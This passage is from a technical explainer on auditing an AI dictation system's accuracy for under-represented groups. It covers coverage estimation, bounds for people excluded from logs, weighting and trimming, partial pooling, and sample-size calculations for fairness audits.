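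An auditor could apply the same method to a dictation product by interviewing a random sample of townspeople, recording their age and ethnicity, and getting their permission to ask the company whether it has records from them. The survey should not recruit people through the product or only online, because it would then reach users more easily than non-users and overstate coverage. Failed matches lead to an underestimate, because if the company can't find a user who registered with an old email address, the auditor will wrongly count that person as missing.

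Low coverage also makes matching imprecise. A census reaches most people, but the test data in the invented example contains only 2% of the town's older residents. In a survey of 200 older people, the auditor would expect four matches, which would give a 95% interval for coverage of about 0.5% to 5%. The auditor could more easily match the survey to the full list of users, which includes 20% of older people, and then separately study the losses between that list and the test data.

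### Asking people whether they use the product

A simpler option is to add a question about the product to a probability survey. The survey already records age and other characteristics, so it can estimate what share of each group uses the product without needing the company's logs. Pew Research Center's figures on chatbot use by age come from questions like this. The answers would also provide the usage rates for the previous section's formula for a group's share of users.

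*Survey Statistics* (2026), from Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, describes the same calculation for voters. Pollsters who know the population's demographic mix can estimate each group's chance of voting, then combine the two to estimate the mix among people who will vote.

Survey estimates can be wrong, though, because some people may not know which company's software transcribes their messages, and keen technology users may be more willing to take the survey. Suppose the survey puts use of the dictation system at 50% among younger people and 25% among older people, when the true figures are 47.5% and 20%. The survey then implies 11,250 users in the town, but the company counts only 10,500. The same article describes a method that would multiply the odds of use in both groups by the same factor, about 0.88, to match the company's total. The estimates become 47%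 and 23%. The figure for older people is still too high because the survey overstated their use more than younger people's, which can't be detected from the company's total.

The question also measures who uses the system, not who appears in the test data, and most of the town's older users never appear there. The survey could ask whether people agreed to logging, but many may not remember. To measure losses after that step, the auditor would need the company's own counts, ideally for users whose group the survey recorded.

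### Coverage without accuracy

All these methods estimate how many people are missing, but not how well the model would work for them. A count was most of what an auditor of SafeGraph's data needed, because the data was meant to measure how many people visited a place. Someone auditing a model's accuracy also needs to know whether the model is less accurate for the missing people.

In the earlier example, two histories produced the same dictation logs and had the same 60% coverage, but the system's true accuracy was 82.5% in one and 70% in the other.

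## What can be said about people who could never appear in the logs?

In both of those histories, everyone in the group had used the dictation system at some point, so an auditor could have measured accuracy in their first sessions. People who own no suitable phone, or whose language the system does not support, have no first session. To say anything about accuracy for them, an auditor has to take a new measurement, make an assumption, or settle for a range of possible values.

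### Missing by chance or by rule

*Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which data can miss people. Under *stochastic under-coverage*, everyone could have been included and chance decided who was. One of the paper's examples is a survey that recruits shoppers at local shopping centres, where a consumer who stayed away during recruitment might well have come. Under *deterministic under-coverage*, some people had zero probability of taking part. An online survey, for instance, can't include people who have no internet access.

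Ordinary weights still work in the stochastic case. Let $D$ be 1 if a person belongs to the pool from which the data could come, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(S=1\mid x)=P(D=1\mid x)\,P(S=1\mid x,D=1).$$

Suppose a company switches on logging for a random 30% of accounts, and 20% of the people with those accounts leave a usable record. Everyone's participation probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so each person in the data gets a weight of about 17 and represents some people whose accounts had logging switched off. The auditor can use the existing weighting method, but the participation model has to cover both stages.

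For someone without a phone, $P(D=1\mid x)$ is zero, so the inverse-probability weight, $1/P(D=1\mid x)$, is undefined. The logs also contain no record of that person to weight.

An empty cell looks the same in the data whether people are missing by chance or because a rule excludes them. Auditors usually have to tell the two apart from what they know about the product, such as its phone requirements, supported languages and age limits. The answer can also depend on the period the logs cover, since someone without a phone this year may buy one next year.

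*On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (Zhang, 2018) shows that post-stratification can work even when some people have no chance of inclusion, provided that being in the data is uncorrelated with the outcome within each cell. Errors arise when a cell is empty or when the excluded people in a cell differ from the others. Wu's indirect check, which compares a further variable recorded in both sources, might reveal such a difference. But Zhang points out that if the variable is related to the outcome, the auditor ought to use it in the weights, and then it can no longer serve as a check.

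### The error that remains

Let $W$ be the share of a group that can never appear in the logs, $\mu_1$ the accuracy for those people, and $\mu_0$ the accuracy for the rest of the group. Group accuracy is

$$\mu=(1-W)\mu_0+W\mu_1.$$

Even if weighting estimates $\mu_0$ perfectly, reporting it as the accuracy for the whole group leaves an error of

$$\mu_0-\mu=W(\mu_0-\mu_1),$$

which is the uncovered share times the difference in accuracy. Ferreira and Goyeneche use the same formula for people whom Uruguay's census missed, alongside the covariance formula that applies to drop-out.

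In the invented town, the system would be right 64% of the time for the 20% of older people without a suitable phone and 74% of the time for the other 80%. The remaining error is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

The error in a group's estimated accuracy depends on the share of that group without phones. In the town, 8% of all adults lack a phone, but the share is 20% among older people and 5% among younger people. If accuracy is 10 points lower for people without phones in both age groups, an estimate based only on people with phones is 2 points too high for older people and 0.5 points too high for younger people. The comparison therefore overstates older people's accuracy relative to younger people's by 1.5 points.

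Weights can sometimes correct this error if accuracy follows a simple pattern. Suppose the town's older residents fall into three age bands, and nobody in the oldest band can use the system.

| Typical age | Share of older people | Accuracy in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 84% |
| 80 | 35% | 76% |
| 90 | 15% | No records |

Post-stratification fails because the test data include no 90-year-olds. But the population's average age is 76.5, and an auditor can match it by giving the 70-year-olds 35% of the weight and the 80-year-olds 65%. This gives an estimated accuracy of 78.8%, which is exactly right if accuracy keeps falling by 8 points per decade, to 68% at age 90. If accuracy at age 90 is 50% instead, the true figure is 76.1%.

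Chen and colleagues show that, in general, calibration to population totals can remove the error if the outcome is a linear function of the matched variables, for excluded people as well as for everyone else. The logs contain no observations of excluded people, so nobody can confirm from the logs that the same linear relationship holds for them.

### Finding people unlike anyone in the logs

Before choosing a remedy, an auditor needs to know how many people the logs exclude and who they are. Chen and colleagues propose splitting the reference sample into people who resemble someone in the logs and people who don't. An auditor can start simply, by comparing the range of each variable in the two sources. Chen and colleagues go further and use a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around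 the points.

Each person in the logs is a point whose coordinates are the recorded characteristics. A member $j$ of the reference sample lies inside the hull if some weighted average of the people in the logs has exactly the same characteristics, so that there are numbers $a_i\ge0$ with

$$\sum_{i\in L}a_i=1\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{i\in L}a_i x_i=x_j.$$

Suppose the logs contain three older people, aged 70, 74 and 84, who use their phones for 20, 4 and 12 hours a week respectively. A 76-year-old who uses a phone for 12 hours a week matches the average of the three and so lies inside the hull. An 82-year-old who uses a phone for 5 hours a week lies outside it, even though both numbers fall within the ranges in the logs, because none of the three is that old and uses a phone that little.

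The auditor treats people inside the hull as covered and people outside it as uncovered, then adds up the survey's design weights for each part to estimate $W$. If $W$ is very small, Chen and colleagues suggest the auditor may ignore the problem. Otherwise, their *hybrid* estimator applies the doubly robust method to the covered part and predicts the outcome for the uncovered part with a model fitted to the logs.

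The hull can only use variables that both sources record. If the survey asks about phone ownership, every log user has the value "yes" and everyone without a phone falls outside the hull. If it records only age and region, people without phones probably fall inside and the method misses them. Using many variables causes the opposite problem, because people who are absent from the logs only by chance will often fall outside too.

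Zhang describes an alternative by Kim and Rao that counts people as covered if someone in the logs is close enough to them. This avoids treating a 50-year-old as covered when the logs contain only 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds. But Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to decide how close is close enough.

### Testing some of the excluded people

A small follow-up study can replace the assumption about excluded people with data. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the auditor draws a random subsample of the reference-sample members outside the hull and measures the outcome for them. The auditor then predicts the outcome for everyone outside the hull, and uses the subsample to estimate how far off those predictions are:

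$$\hat\mu_1=\frac{1}{\hat N_1}\Big\{\sum_{i\in R_1}d_i\,m(x_i)+\sum_{i\in F}d_i\,d_i'\,[M_i-m(x_i)]\Big\}.$$

Here $R_1$ is the part of the reference sample outside the hull, $F$ is the follow-up subsample, $d_i$ is the survey's design weight, $d_i'$ is the extra weight for being chosen from $R_1$, and $\hat N_1$ is the estimated number of uncovered people.

Suppose a survey of 200 older townspeople finds 40 without a suitable phone, and a model fitted to the logs predicts 74% accuracy for them. The auditor lends phones to a random ten and finds that the system is right 64% of the time. The predictions are therefore about 10 points too high. The estimate for people without phones becomes 64%, and the estimate for all older people becomes 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 64% = 72%. (Ten people are far too few for a precise answer.)

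Zhang describes a follow-up that needs even fewer assumptions. The auditor takes a random sample of everyone missing from the data, including people who could never have appeared in it. The auditor then combines the results for people in the data and people missing from it, weighting each group by its known size. The estimate is valid however the logs arose. This follow-up saves a lot of work when the logs cover most of the population, but the dictation test data includes only 2% of older people, so here it would amount to a new survey.

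### Six estimators in a simulation

Chen and colleagues compared six estimators in a simulated population of 20,000 people with three recorded characteristics. They excluded either nobody or the 20% or 40% of people with the least access to the survey. In each of 5,000 runs, they drew a skewed sample of about 1,000 people from those who remained and a reference sample of 500 from the whole population. The outcome was a number that depended on the characteristics either linearly or with an added curve, but the outcome models always assumed a linear relationship. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true mean.

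| Estimator | Straight line, 40% excluded | Curve, nobody excluded | Curve, 20% excluded | Curve, 40% excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 21.8% | 16.5% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.7% | −0.2% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Outcome-model prediction | 0.4% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Doubly robust | 0.4% | −0.2% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Calibrated weighting | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
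| Hybrid, using the hull | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Hull with follow-up | 0.1% | – | −2.5% | −1.6% |

When the straight-line assumption was correct, all six estimators did well, even with 40% of people excluded. When it was wrong and the data excluded people, only the follow-up estimator stayed close to the truth on average. It required testing only about 20 or 40 more people, but such small samples made its estimates noisy. When the true relationship was curved and 40% of people were excluded, its typical error in a single run was about 11% of the mean, compared with about 9% for the hybrid estimator.

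The last column shows the risk of extrapolating. The true mean was 3.42 for the excluded people and 3.59 for the others, so a perfect estimate for the covered 60% alone would have been only 1.9% too high for the whole population. The hybrid estimator's error was about four times as large, apparently because the straight-line model predicted a higher mean for the excluded people than for the others, rather than a lower one.

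The conditions also favored the hull, which classified more than 97% of people correctly because access depended only on the three recorded characteristics.

*Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (Czerniawska, Chlebicki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test that excluded a quarter of the population by rule. The 95% intervals from regression predictions contained the truth in 97% of runs for a straight-line outcome but only 30% for a curved one. For the curved outcome, coverage was 96% when people were missing by chance instead, and nearest-neighbour matching reached 92% even when people were excluded by rule. A flexible method can help, at least when exclusion depends only on recorded characteristics, as it did here.

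### The range without assumptions

Accuracy for the excluded people can't be below 0% or above 100%. Putting those two values into the formula for $\mu$ gives bounds that need no assumption about them:

$$(1-W)\mu_0\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;(1-W)\mu_0+W.$$

In a second hypothetical town, 30% of older people can never appear in the logs, and accuracy is 72% among the rest. The lower bound on accuracy for all older people is 0.7 × 72% = 50.4%, and the upper bound is 30 points higher, at 80.4%. The range is always as wide as the uncovered share.

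If the auditor assumes that accuracy for the excluded people is within $\delta$ of accuracy for the rest, the range shrinks to $\mu_0\pm W\delta$.

| Assumption about the excluded people | Their accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 50.4% to 80.4% |
| No better served than the rest | 0% to 72% | 50.4% to 72% |
| Within 20 points of the rest | 52% to 92% | 66% to 78% |
| Within 10 points of the rest | 62% to 82% | 69% to 75% |
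| No better served, and at most 20 points worse | 52% to 72% | 66% to 72% |

We can answer some questions without making any assumptions about the people who can never appear in the logs. Suppose 5% of younger people in this town can never appear, and accuracy is 92% among the rest. Accuracy for all younger people then lies between 87.4% and 92.4%, so it must be at least 7 points higher than accuracy for older people.

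The bounds account only for uncertainty about the excluded people. If errors have driven users away and the 72% is itself too high, the whole range is too high. The uncovered share is also an estimate, and if it could be anywhere from 25% to 35%, the range without assumptions widens to 46.8%–81.8%.

### Choosing a limit

*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) describes ways to choose and report such a limit. It covers experiments whose results a government might apply to people who could never have taken part, and its bias formula is the same, with treatment effect in place of accuracy.

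One of Huang's tools is *benchmarking*, which estimates how much the result would have changed if the data had lacked a subgroup that it contains. In an earlier example, the dictation system was right 82% of the time for older people who often used technology and 62% for others. An auditor could take that 20-point difference as the limit on how far accuracy for people without phones differs from accuracy for phone owners. This limit could be too small, because people without phones may differ from phone owners by more than phone owners differ from each other. Huang also warns that a very uniform sample makes a result look robust but leaves more of the population's variety outside the data.

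Analysts can also calculate how different the excluded people would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a public agency in the second town requires 70% accuracy for older people. The estimate of 72% for the covered people meets the requirement, but the whole group fails if accuracy for the excluded 30% is below 65.3%, only 6.7 points lower than for the covered people. If the requirement were 65%, the group would fail only if accuracy for the excluded people were below 48.7%.

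Huang combines the excluded share and the strength of the difference into one number, the *overlap robustness value*. In an experiment in northern Uganda, young adults who received cash grants did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who did not. Weighting to the region's population reduced this estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had completed an application and passed a screening, which some people in the region could never have done. The robustness value was 0.37, which means the effect could be zero if the experiment excluded 37% of the population and being excluded explained 37% of the variation in how people respond to the grant. For earnings, the value was only 0.18. Other combinations of share and difference could also reduce the effects to zero, so Huang advises against reporting this number alone.

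### How far fairness metrics can move

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate this kind of analysis for measures that compare groups. Their method needs only three inputs for each person in the data: the group, the true label and the model's prediction. The auditor then takes three steps:

1. Draw a diagram of cause and effect that shows what inclusion in the data depends on.
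2. Choose a *sensitivity parameter*, which for selection is the share of the population that the data leaves out.
3. Have a computer search for the highest and lowest values of the metric that are consistent with the data, the diagram and that share, and repeat the search for other shares.

The researchers applied this to 14 datasets common in fairness research. On each, they trained 18 classifiers, one for every combination of three model types and six definitions of fairness. They studied selection and two other problems, including inaccurate labels.

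Demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each group a positive prediction, changed least. Measures that also use the true label changed more. Predictive parity, which compares how often a given prediction is right in each group, generally changed most, though the order varied between datasets. One model was trained on American census data to equalise error rates between groups. A combination of 5% inaccurate labels and 5% missing people was enough for the worst-case gap in its error rates to reach the maximum possible value.

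Arithmetic probably explains part of the pattern. Suppose the data leaves out 5% of a population, and the observed members of a group make up 9.5% of the population. If all the missing people belong to this group, they are about a third of it. If a fifth of the observed members have a disease and all the missing people have it too, the missing people are 72% of the group's cases, so the data barely constrains the group's true-positive rate. Accuracy, which Fawkes and colleagues did not test, averages over the whole group, so it should be less sensitive to missing people than measures that average over one part of the group. A single missing share for the whole population allows all the missing people to be in one group, so it can be too coarse when an auditor knows how many are missing from each group.

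An assumption can narrow these ranges a lot even if it is false. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others to see which ones produce the result.

### Later work

Most of the newer research deals with *selective labels*, where the auditor has a record of everyone but lacks some of the correct answers. A bank, for example, knows who applied for a loan but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid it. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, credit Rambachan and colleagues with bounds on a model's performance under various assumptions about selection. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions that keep the true gap between two or more groups below a chosen limit. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification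 Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, bound measures of whether a prediction would change if a person's race, age or sex were different, and apply their method to scores that predict reoffending.

Liu and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes recommend a better model without knowing the missing answers. They fill in each missing answer with the current yes-or-no model's prediction, which is the most favourable case for that model. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups, and its rates of yes predictions for the two groups are at least as close, it is better whatever the true answers are. But the method requires some observed answers of both kinds among people with any given characteristics, so it can't help with a group that has no answers.

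Newer weighting methods still have this problem. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate participation, and *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) allows participation to depend on the outcome, but both assume that everyone has some chance of being in the data.

### Extrapolate, report a range or narrow the claim

An auditor who can't test the excluded people has three options. One is to extrapolate with an outcome model, which gives a single figure for the whole population of interest. This is most defensible when the excluded share is small and the excluded people differ only slightly, in recorded ways, from people in the logs. Chen and colleagues consider it potentially reliable if the auditor trusts the model and each variable has the same range in both sources. Extrapolating from phone owners to people without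 phones fails the range condition, because everyone in the logs owns a phone. Zhang is more sceptical, arguing that extending a pattern to people with no chance of inclusion can rest only on belief, not evidence.

Reporting bounds avoids that assumption. Huang objects that bounds without assumptions are often extremely wide, especially when many people are missing. The public agency could not tell from a range of 50.4% to 80.4% whether the system meets its 70% requirement. A stated limit on the difference makes the range more useful, and readers who find the limit too optimistic can substitute their own.

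The auditor can also narrow the stated population and report 72% for older people who could use the system. The auditor then makes no claim about people the data could not include, and the figure can be the right one for some purposes. But Huang points out that it answers a different question from the original. It would be a poor basis for replacing a paper form with dictation, because the people it leaves out are the ones most likely to need the form.

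For most audits, the best report probably combines the last two options. It would give the accuracy for people who could appear, the share of the group who could not, and the range for the whole group under a stated limit. An extrapolated figure can be useful as one point within that range, but shouldn't replace it. In the agency's case, the system would fail if it were only 6.7 points less accurate for people without phones, so the agency should test it on some of them before withdrawing the form.

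## How many test cases does a small group need?

In an earlier example, weighting older people in the dictation logs by technology use lowered the measured accuracy for this group from 80% to 72%. Each frequent user got a weight of 0.56 and each infrequent user a weight of 5. Suppose the logs contain one case from each of 500 older people, 450 of whom are frequent users. The 50 infrequent users then account for half of the total weight, so the weighted estimate is less precise than an estimate from 500 people would normally be.

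### What uneven weights cost

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out a simple formula for the loss. If the results are independent and all have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, the variance of a weighted average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

An unweighted random sample of $m$ people has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective sample size:

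$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the weights add up to 500 and their squares add up to about 1,389, so the effective sample size is 500²/1,389 = 180. At 72% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points for a random sample of 500 and 6.6 points for a random sample of 180.

Collecting more logs from frequent users hardly helps. Another 4,050 frequent users would raise the effective sample size from 180 to 198, while another 50 infrequent users would raise it to 327.

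Kish's formula is an approximation. The system is right 82% of the time for frequent users and 62% of the time for the others, so results vary more among the people with the large weights. Allowing for that lowers the effective sample size to 160 and widens the margin of error to 7 points. The formula also doesn't account for bias, which was the main problem with the Facebook vaccination survey.

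### Capping the largest weights

Analysts often limit the damage by *trimming*, which means reducing any weight above a set maximum to that maximum. If the auditor caps the weight of 5 at 2.5, infrequent users count for a third of the estimate instead of half. The effective sample size rises to about 310, but the expected estimate becomes 75.3%, which is 3.3 points too high.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the sample size. The last column combines bias and random error by adding their squares and taking the square root.

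| Older people in the logs | Weights | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Full | 0 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 100 | Capped | +3.3 points | 5.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 500 | Full | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | Capped | +3.3 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |

The same cap helps with 100 people and hurts with 500, so a sensible cap loosens as the sample grows. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) limit each weight to $\sqrt R$ times the average weight, where $R$ is the number of items weighted. Their items are simulated model settings rather than people. With 100 items the limit is 10 times the average, and with 10,000 it is 100 times.

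An auditor can calculate how much precision trimming the weights adds, but usually not how much bias. The direction of the bias is easier to guess, because trimming moves the estimate back towards the unweighted one. If the model works worst for the people with the largest weights, trimming makes it look more accurate than it is. Reporting the estimate with and without the cap on weights at least shows readers how much the cap changes it.

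### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Instead of limiting the influence of a few people, an auditor can use information from other groups to steady the estimate. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, the method behind the Xbox election estimates, does this in four steps:

1. Divide the target population into cells by every useful variable that both the logs and a census or survey record, such as age, area and technology use.
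2. Fit a regression to the logs that predicts the chance that the AI model is right in each cell.
3. Use the regression to predict accuracy in every cell, including cells with no test cases.
4. Post-stratify as usual, with the predictions in place of the measured cell averages.

A simple regression for the second step is

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_c)=\beta_0+\alpha^{\text{age}}_{c}+\alpha^{\text{area}}_{c}+\alpha^{\text{use}}_{c},$$

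where $p_c$ is accuracy in cell $c$ and $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Each $\alpha$ is the effect of belonging to one category, such as one district. The model is *multilevel* because it treats the effects of all districts as draws from a single distribution, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. If districts with plenty of data have similar accuracy, the model concludes that districts vary little and pulls a noisy district strongly towards the rest. If they differ widely, it leaves each district closer to its own results.

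Because the model gives a prediction for every cell, an auditor can use many more variables than with simple post-stratification. But if a cell is empty because the sampling rules exclude those people, such as people without phones, its prediction is still an extrapolation.

### What happens to a group unlike the rest

Drawing estimates together in this way is called partial pooling. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the formula for a standard version that works directly on group averages:

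$$\hat\mu_a=\gamma_a z_a+(1-\gamma_a)\,r_a,\qquad \gamma_a=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_a}.$$

Here $z_a$ is the accuracy measured for the group, $d_a$ is its sampling variance, $r_a$ is the accuracy predicted from the other groups, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of true group accuracies around such predictions. A group with few cases has a large $d_a$, so its estimate depends mostly on the other groups.

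Suppose the system is right on 60% of a group's cases, the accuracy predicted from the other groups is 80%, and true accuracies typically differ from that prediction by about 5 points. If each case has a variance of 0.16, the results are as follows.

| Test cases from the group | Weight on the group's own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 74.4% |
| 100 | 61% | 67.8% |
| 500 | 89% | 62.3% |

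With 25 cases, the group's own result has a standard error of 8 points, so the 60% could be partly bad luck. If the group's true accuracy is 5 points from the prediction, pooling cuts the typical error from 8 points to about 4. If its true accuracy is 60%, pooling raises the typical error from 8 points to nearly 15, almost all of it from overstating the group's accuracy. Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across many groups but less accurate for the few that differ most, which may be the ones an audit is meant to find.

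*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) warns that such estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, and advises readers to examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates. Giving the regression a variable that explains why the group differs also helps. If the auditor records accent, and other groups with a similar accent average 65%, the estimate from 25 cases falls from 74.4% to 63.6%.

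### Earlier methods for AI evaluation

Miller and colleagues applied partial pooling to AI models that give each case a score, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. They fit a second model, the *evaluation model*, which describes how the scores depend on the group, the true outcome and other characteristics. They then simulate many scores from it and use them to calculate the AUC, false-positive rate or positive predictive value. Before trusting the result, an analyst checks whether the evaluation model describes held-out scores better than a simple curve fitted to each group separately. If it doesn't, the analyst uses the group's own data instead.

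They tested the method on simulated heart-disease scores and on a real model of hospital readmission. For the real model, they treated results from 96,229 admissions of people with diabetes as the truth and tried to estimate them from samples of 5,000. The gains were largest for small groups. In all six simulations, at least one evaluation model beat the standard estimates. But when the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, an evaluation model without those combinations did worse than no pooling, although the check detected this failure. The confidence intervals were slightly too narrow.

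The method needs scores, so it can't handle a speech recogniser's word error rate. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, avoid that restriction by modelling the accuracy figures themselves. They start with the measured figure $Z_a$ for each group, describe the group by a list of features $\phi^a$, and choose the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

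$$\sum_a\frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|.$$

The features include one for each age band, race and gender, which let related groups share information, and one for each exact combination, which lets a group differ from what its age, race and gender would separately predict. The first sum keeps estimates close to the measured figures, especially the precise ones, and the second keeps the model simple. With $\lambda=0$, every group keeps its measured figure, and with a very large $\lambda$, all groups get the same one. Cross-validation selects a value in between by repeatedly holding out part of the data and checking how well the model predicts it.

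Herlihy and colleagues used the same diabetes records, treating results from 73,988 admissions as the truth and testing methods on samples of 5,000. Dividing patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups, but a quarter had fewer than 10 cases, and one sample included only six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression was much more accurate than the standard method, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without being less reliable. It also outperformed model-based metrics. Two much older and simpler pooling formulas did about as well, so the more elaborate features of structured regression added little accuracy in this test.

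Herlihy and colleagues' second test used published results from five commercial speech recognisers. The data contained 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found evidence that race and gender combined in a way their separate effects didn't explain. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, that evidence disappeared and the intervals became much wider. The method also pulled the estimates for the extreme groups, Black men and white women, towards the middle, and the pull was stronger when the clips were averaged by speaker. The true values weren't known, so nobody can say whether this improved the estimates.

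SureMap, a direct successor, lets several organisations that use the same AI model pool results by sharing only group averages and counts. In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained an income-prediction model on Californian census data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. Pooling results across them typically halved the error and improved the estimates in all but two. A town with few older dictation users could pool its results with those of other towns in the same way, if all of them measured accuracy for comparable people.

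The newest follow-up suggests that pooling helps little without additional information. Kawano and colleagues sampled 932 of 9,324 benchmark questions and estimated a language model's accuracy on each of 34 types of task, with about 27 questions per type. Without pooling, the typical error was 8.2 points. Pulling the estimates towards a common average barely reduced it, but adding how often earlier models had answered the questions correctly, and grouping related tasks, reduced it to 5.9 points. The size of the gain may be different for groups of people than for types of task.

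Kawano and colleagues also offer a way to choose between pooled and unpooled estimates when the true values are unknown. They set aside part of the sample, compare each method's estimates with that part, and subtract the error due to chance. This procedure ranked seven methods correctly in one sample of chatbot satisfaction ratings. But the score is an average over all the groups, so the method with the best score could still misrepresent one unusual group.

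### HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, combined partial pooling with census weights in HUMAINE, a large evaluation of chatbots. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and recorded each person's age, ethnicity and politics. Participants filled quotas in 22 overlapping groups, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34, for example, could take part in three.

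Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous language models at once, for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on overall quality and on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and trust. The study covered 28 models.

Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. That sounds like plenty, but it leaves only about 130 to 190 per model in each group, so Petrova and colleagues pooled the data. They gave every model $i$ an overall skill, $\theta_i$, and an adjustment for each demographic group. For a given participant, the advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ is

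$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}(\Delta_i-\Delta_j),\qquad \Delta_i=u_i^{\text{age}}+u_i^{\text{ethnicity}}+u_i^{\text{politics}}.$$

A larger $\eta$ makes a win for model $i$ more likely, and a separate parameter controls how often people declare ties. The researchers initially assumed that the demographic adjustments were small, but allowed them to grow to fit the data. To get each model's final score, they averaged its adjustments, weighted by census shares for age, ethnicity and politics, and added the result to its overall skill.

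Because the additive model sums the three effects, the researchers needed only separate population shares for each characteristic. But if older Black participants preferred an AI model for reasons that neither older people nor Black people shared in general, the additive model would miss that preference. Raking also needs only separate shares, and it has a similar weakness.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, had a 95.6% probability of ranking first. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth.

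A sample with too many young people would therefore probably give a misleading ranking. The size of the shifts is harder to interpret, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny difference in skill can move one of them several places.

HUMAINE measures which answers people prefer, and preference can differ greatly from accuracy. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of technical tests. All participants came from Prolific, a paid research panel run by the company that employs all three authors. People who join such a panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. The study did not weight on education or gender. Unlike the Xbox poll, it had no election result to compare with. It therefore shows that an AI evaluation can use these methods on a large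 scale, but not that they brought the scores closer to the truth.

### How many new cases to collect

If an auditor can test a random sample of a group, the required size follows from the usual margin of error. For accuracy $p$ and a 95% margin of $e$,

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

At 80% accuracy, a margin of 3 points requires 683 cases, each from a different person. A margin of 10 points requires 62, and a margin of 1 point requires 6,147. A group's size in the population hardly matters unless the sample includes a large part of the group, so a small minority needs about as many cases as a large majority.

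With the weights from the start of this section, 500 logged cases give an estimate only as precise as 180 random ones would, so the auditor would need about 1,900 logged cases from older people to match 683 random ones. If older people supply 5% of the test data, the auditor would need about 38,000 test cases in all.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. If the system is right on all 10 of a group's cases, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though the system could still be wrong on other cases. The Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues used for their clusters of X-rays, gives a range of 72% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, switches to a different interval for the AUC when a group has 50 cases or fewer.

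Often the question is whether accuracy differs between two groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the total number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $\tau$ at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{\tau}\right)^2,\qquad \sigma_g=\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}.$$

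This assumes that the auditor divides the cases in proportion to $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. To detect the gap between 92% accuracy for younger people and 80% for older people, the auditor needs 246 cases, of which 147 should come from older people because their results vary more. Drawing cases at random from logs in which 5% come from older people would take almost 1,800. Smaller gaps require many more cases even with the best allocation: 1,800 to distinguish 85% from 80%, and about 5,250 to distinguish 83% from 80%.

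The number of cases needed also depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues calculated it for an income-prediction model, comparing white and Black Americans. Detecting a 9-point gap in how often the model predicted a high income would take 855 cases. Detecting an 11-point gap in the true-positive rate would take 1,379, because only people who actually have high incomes count toward that rate. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in the negative predictive value would take 846,671.

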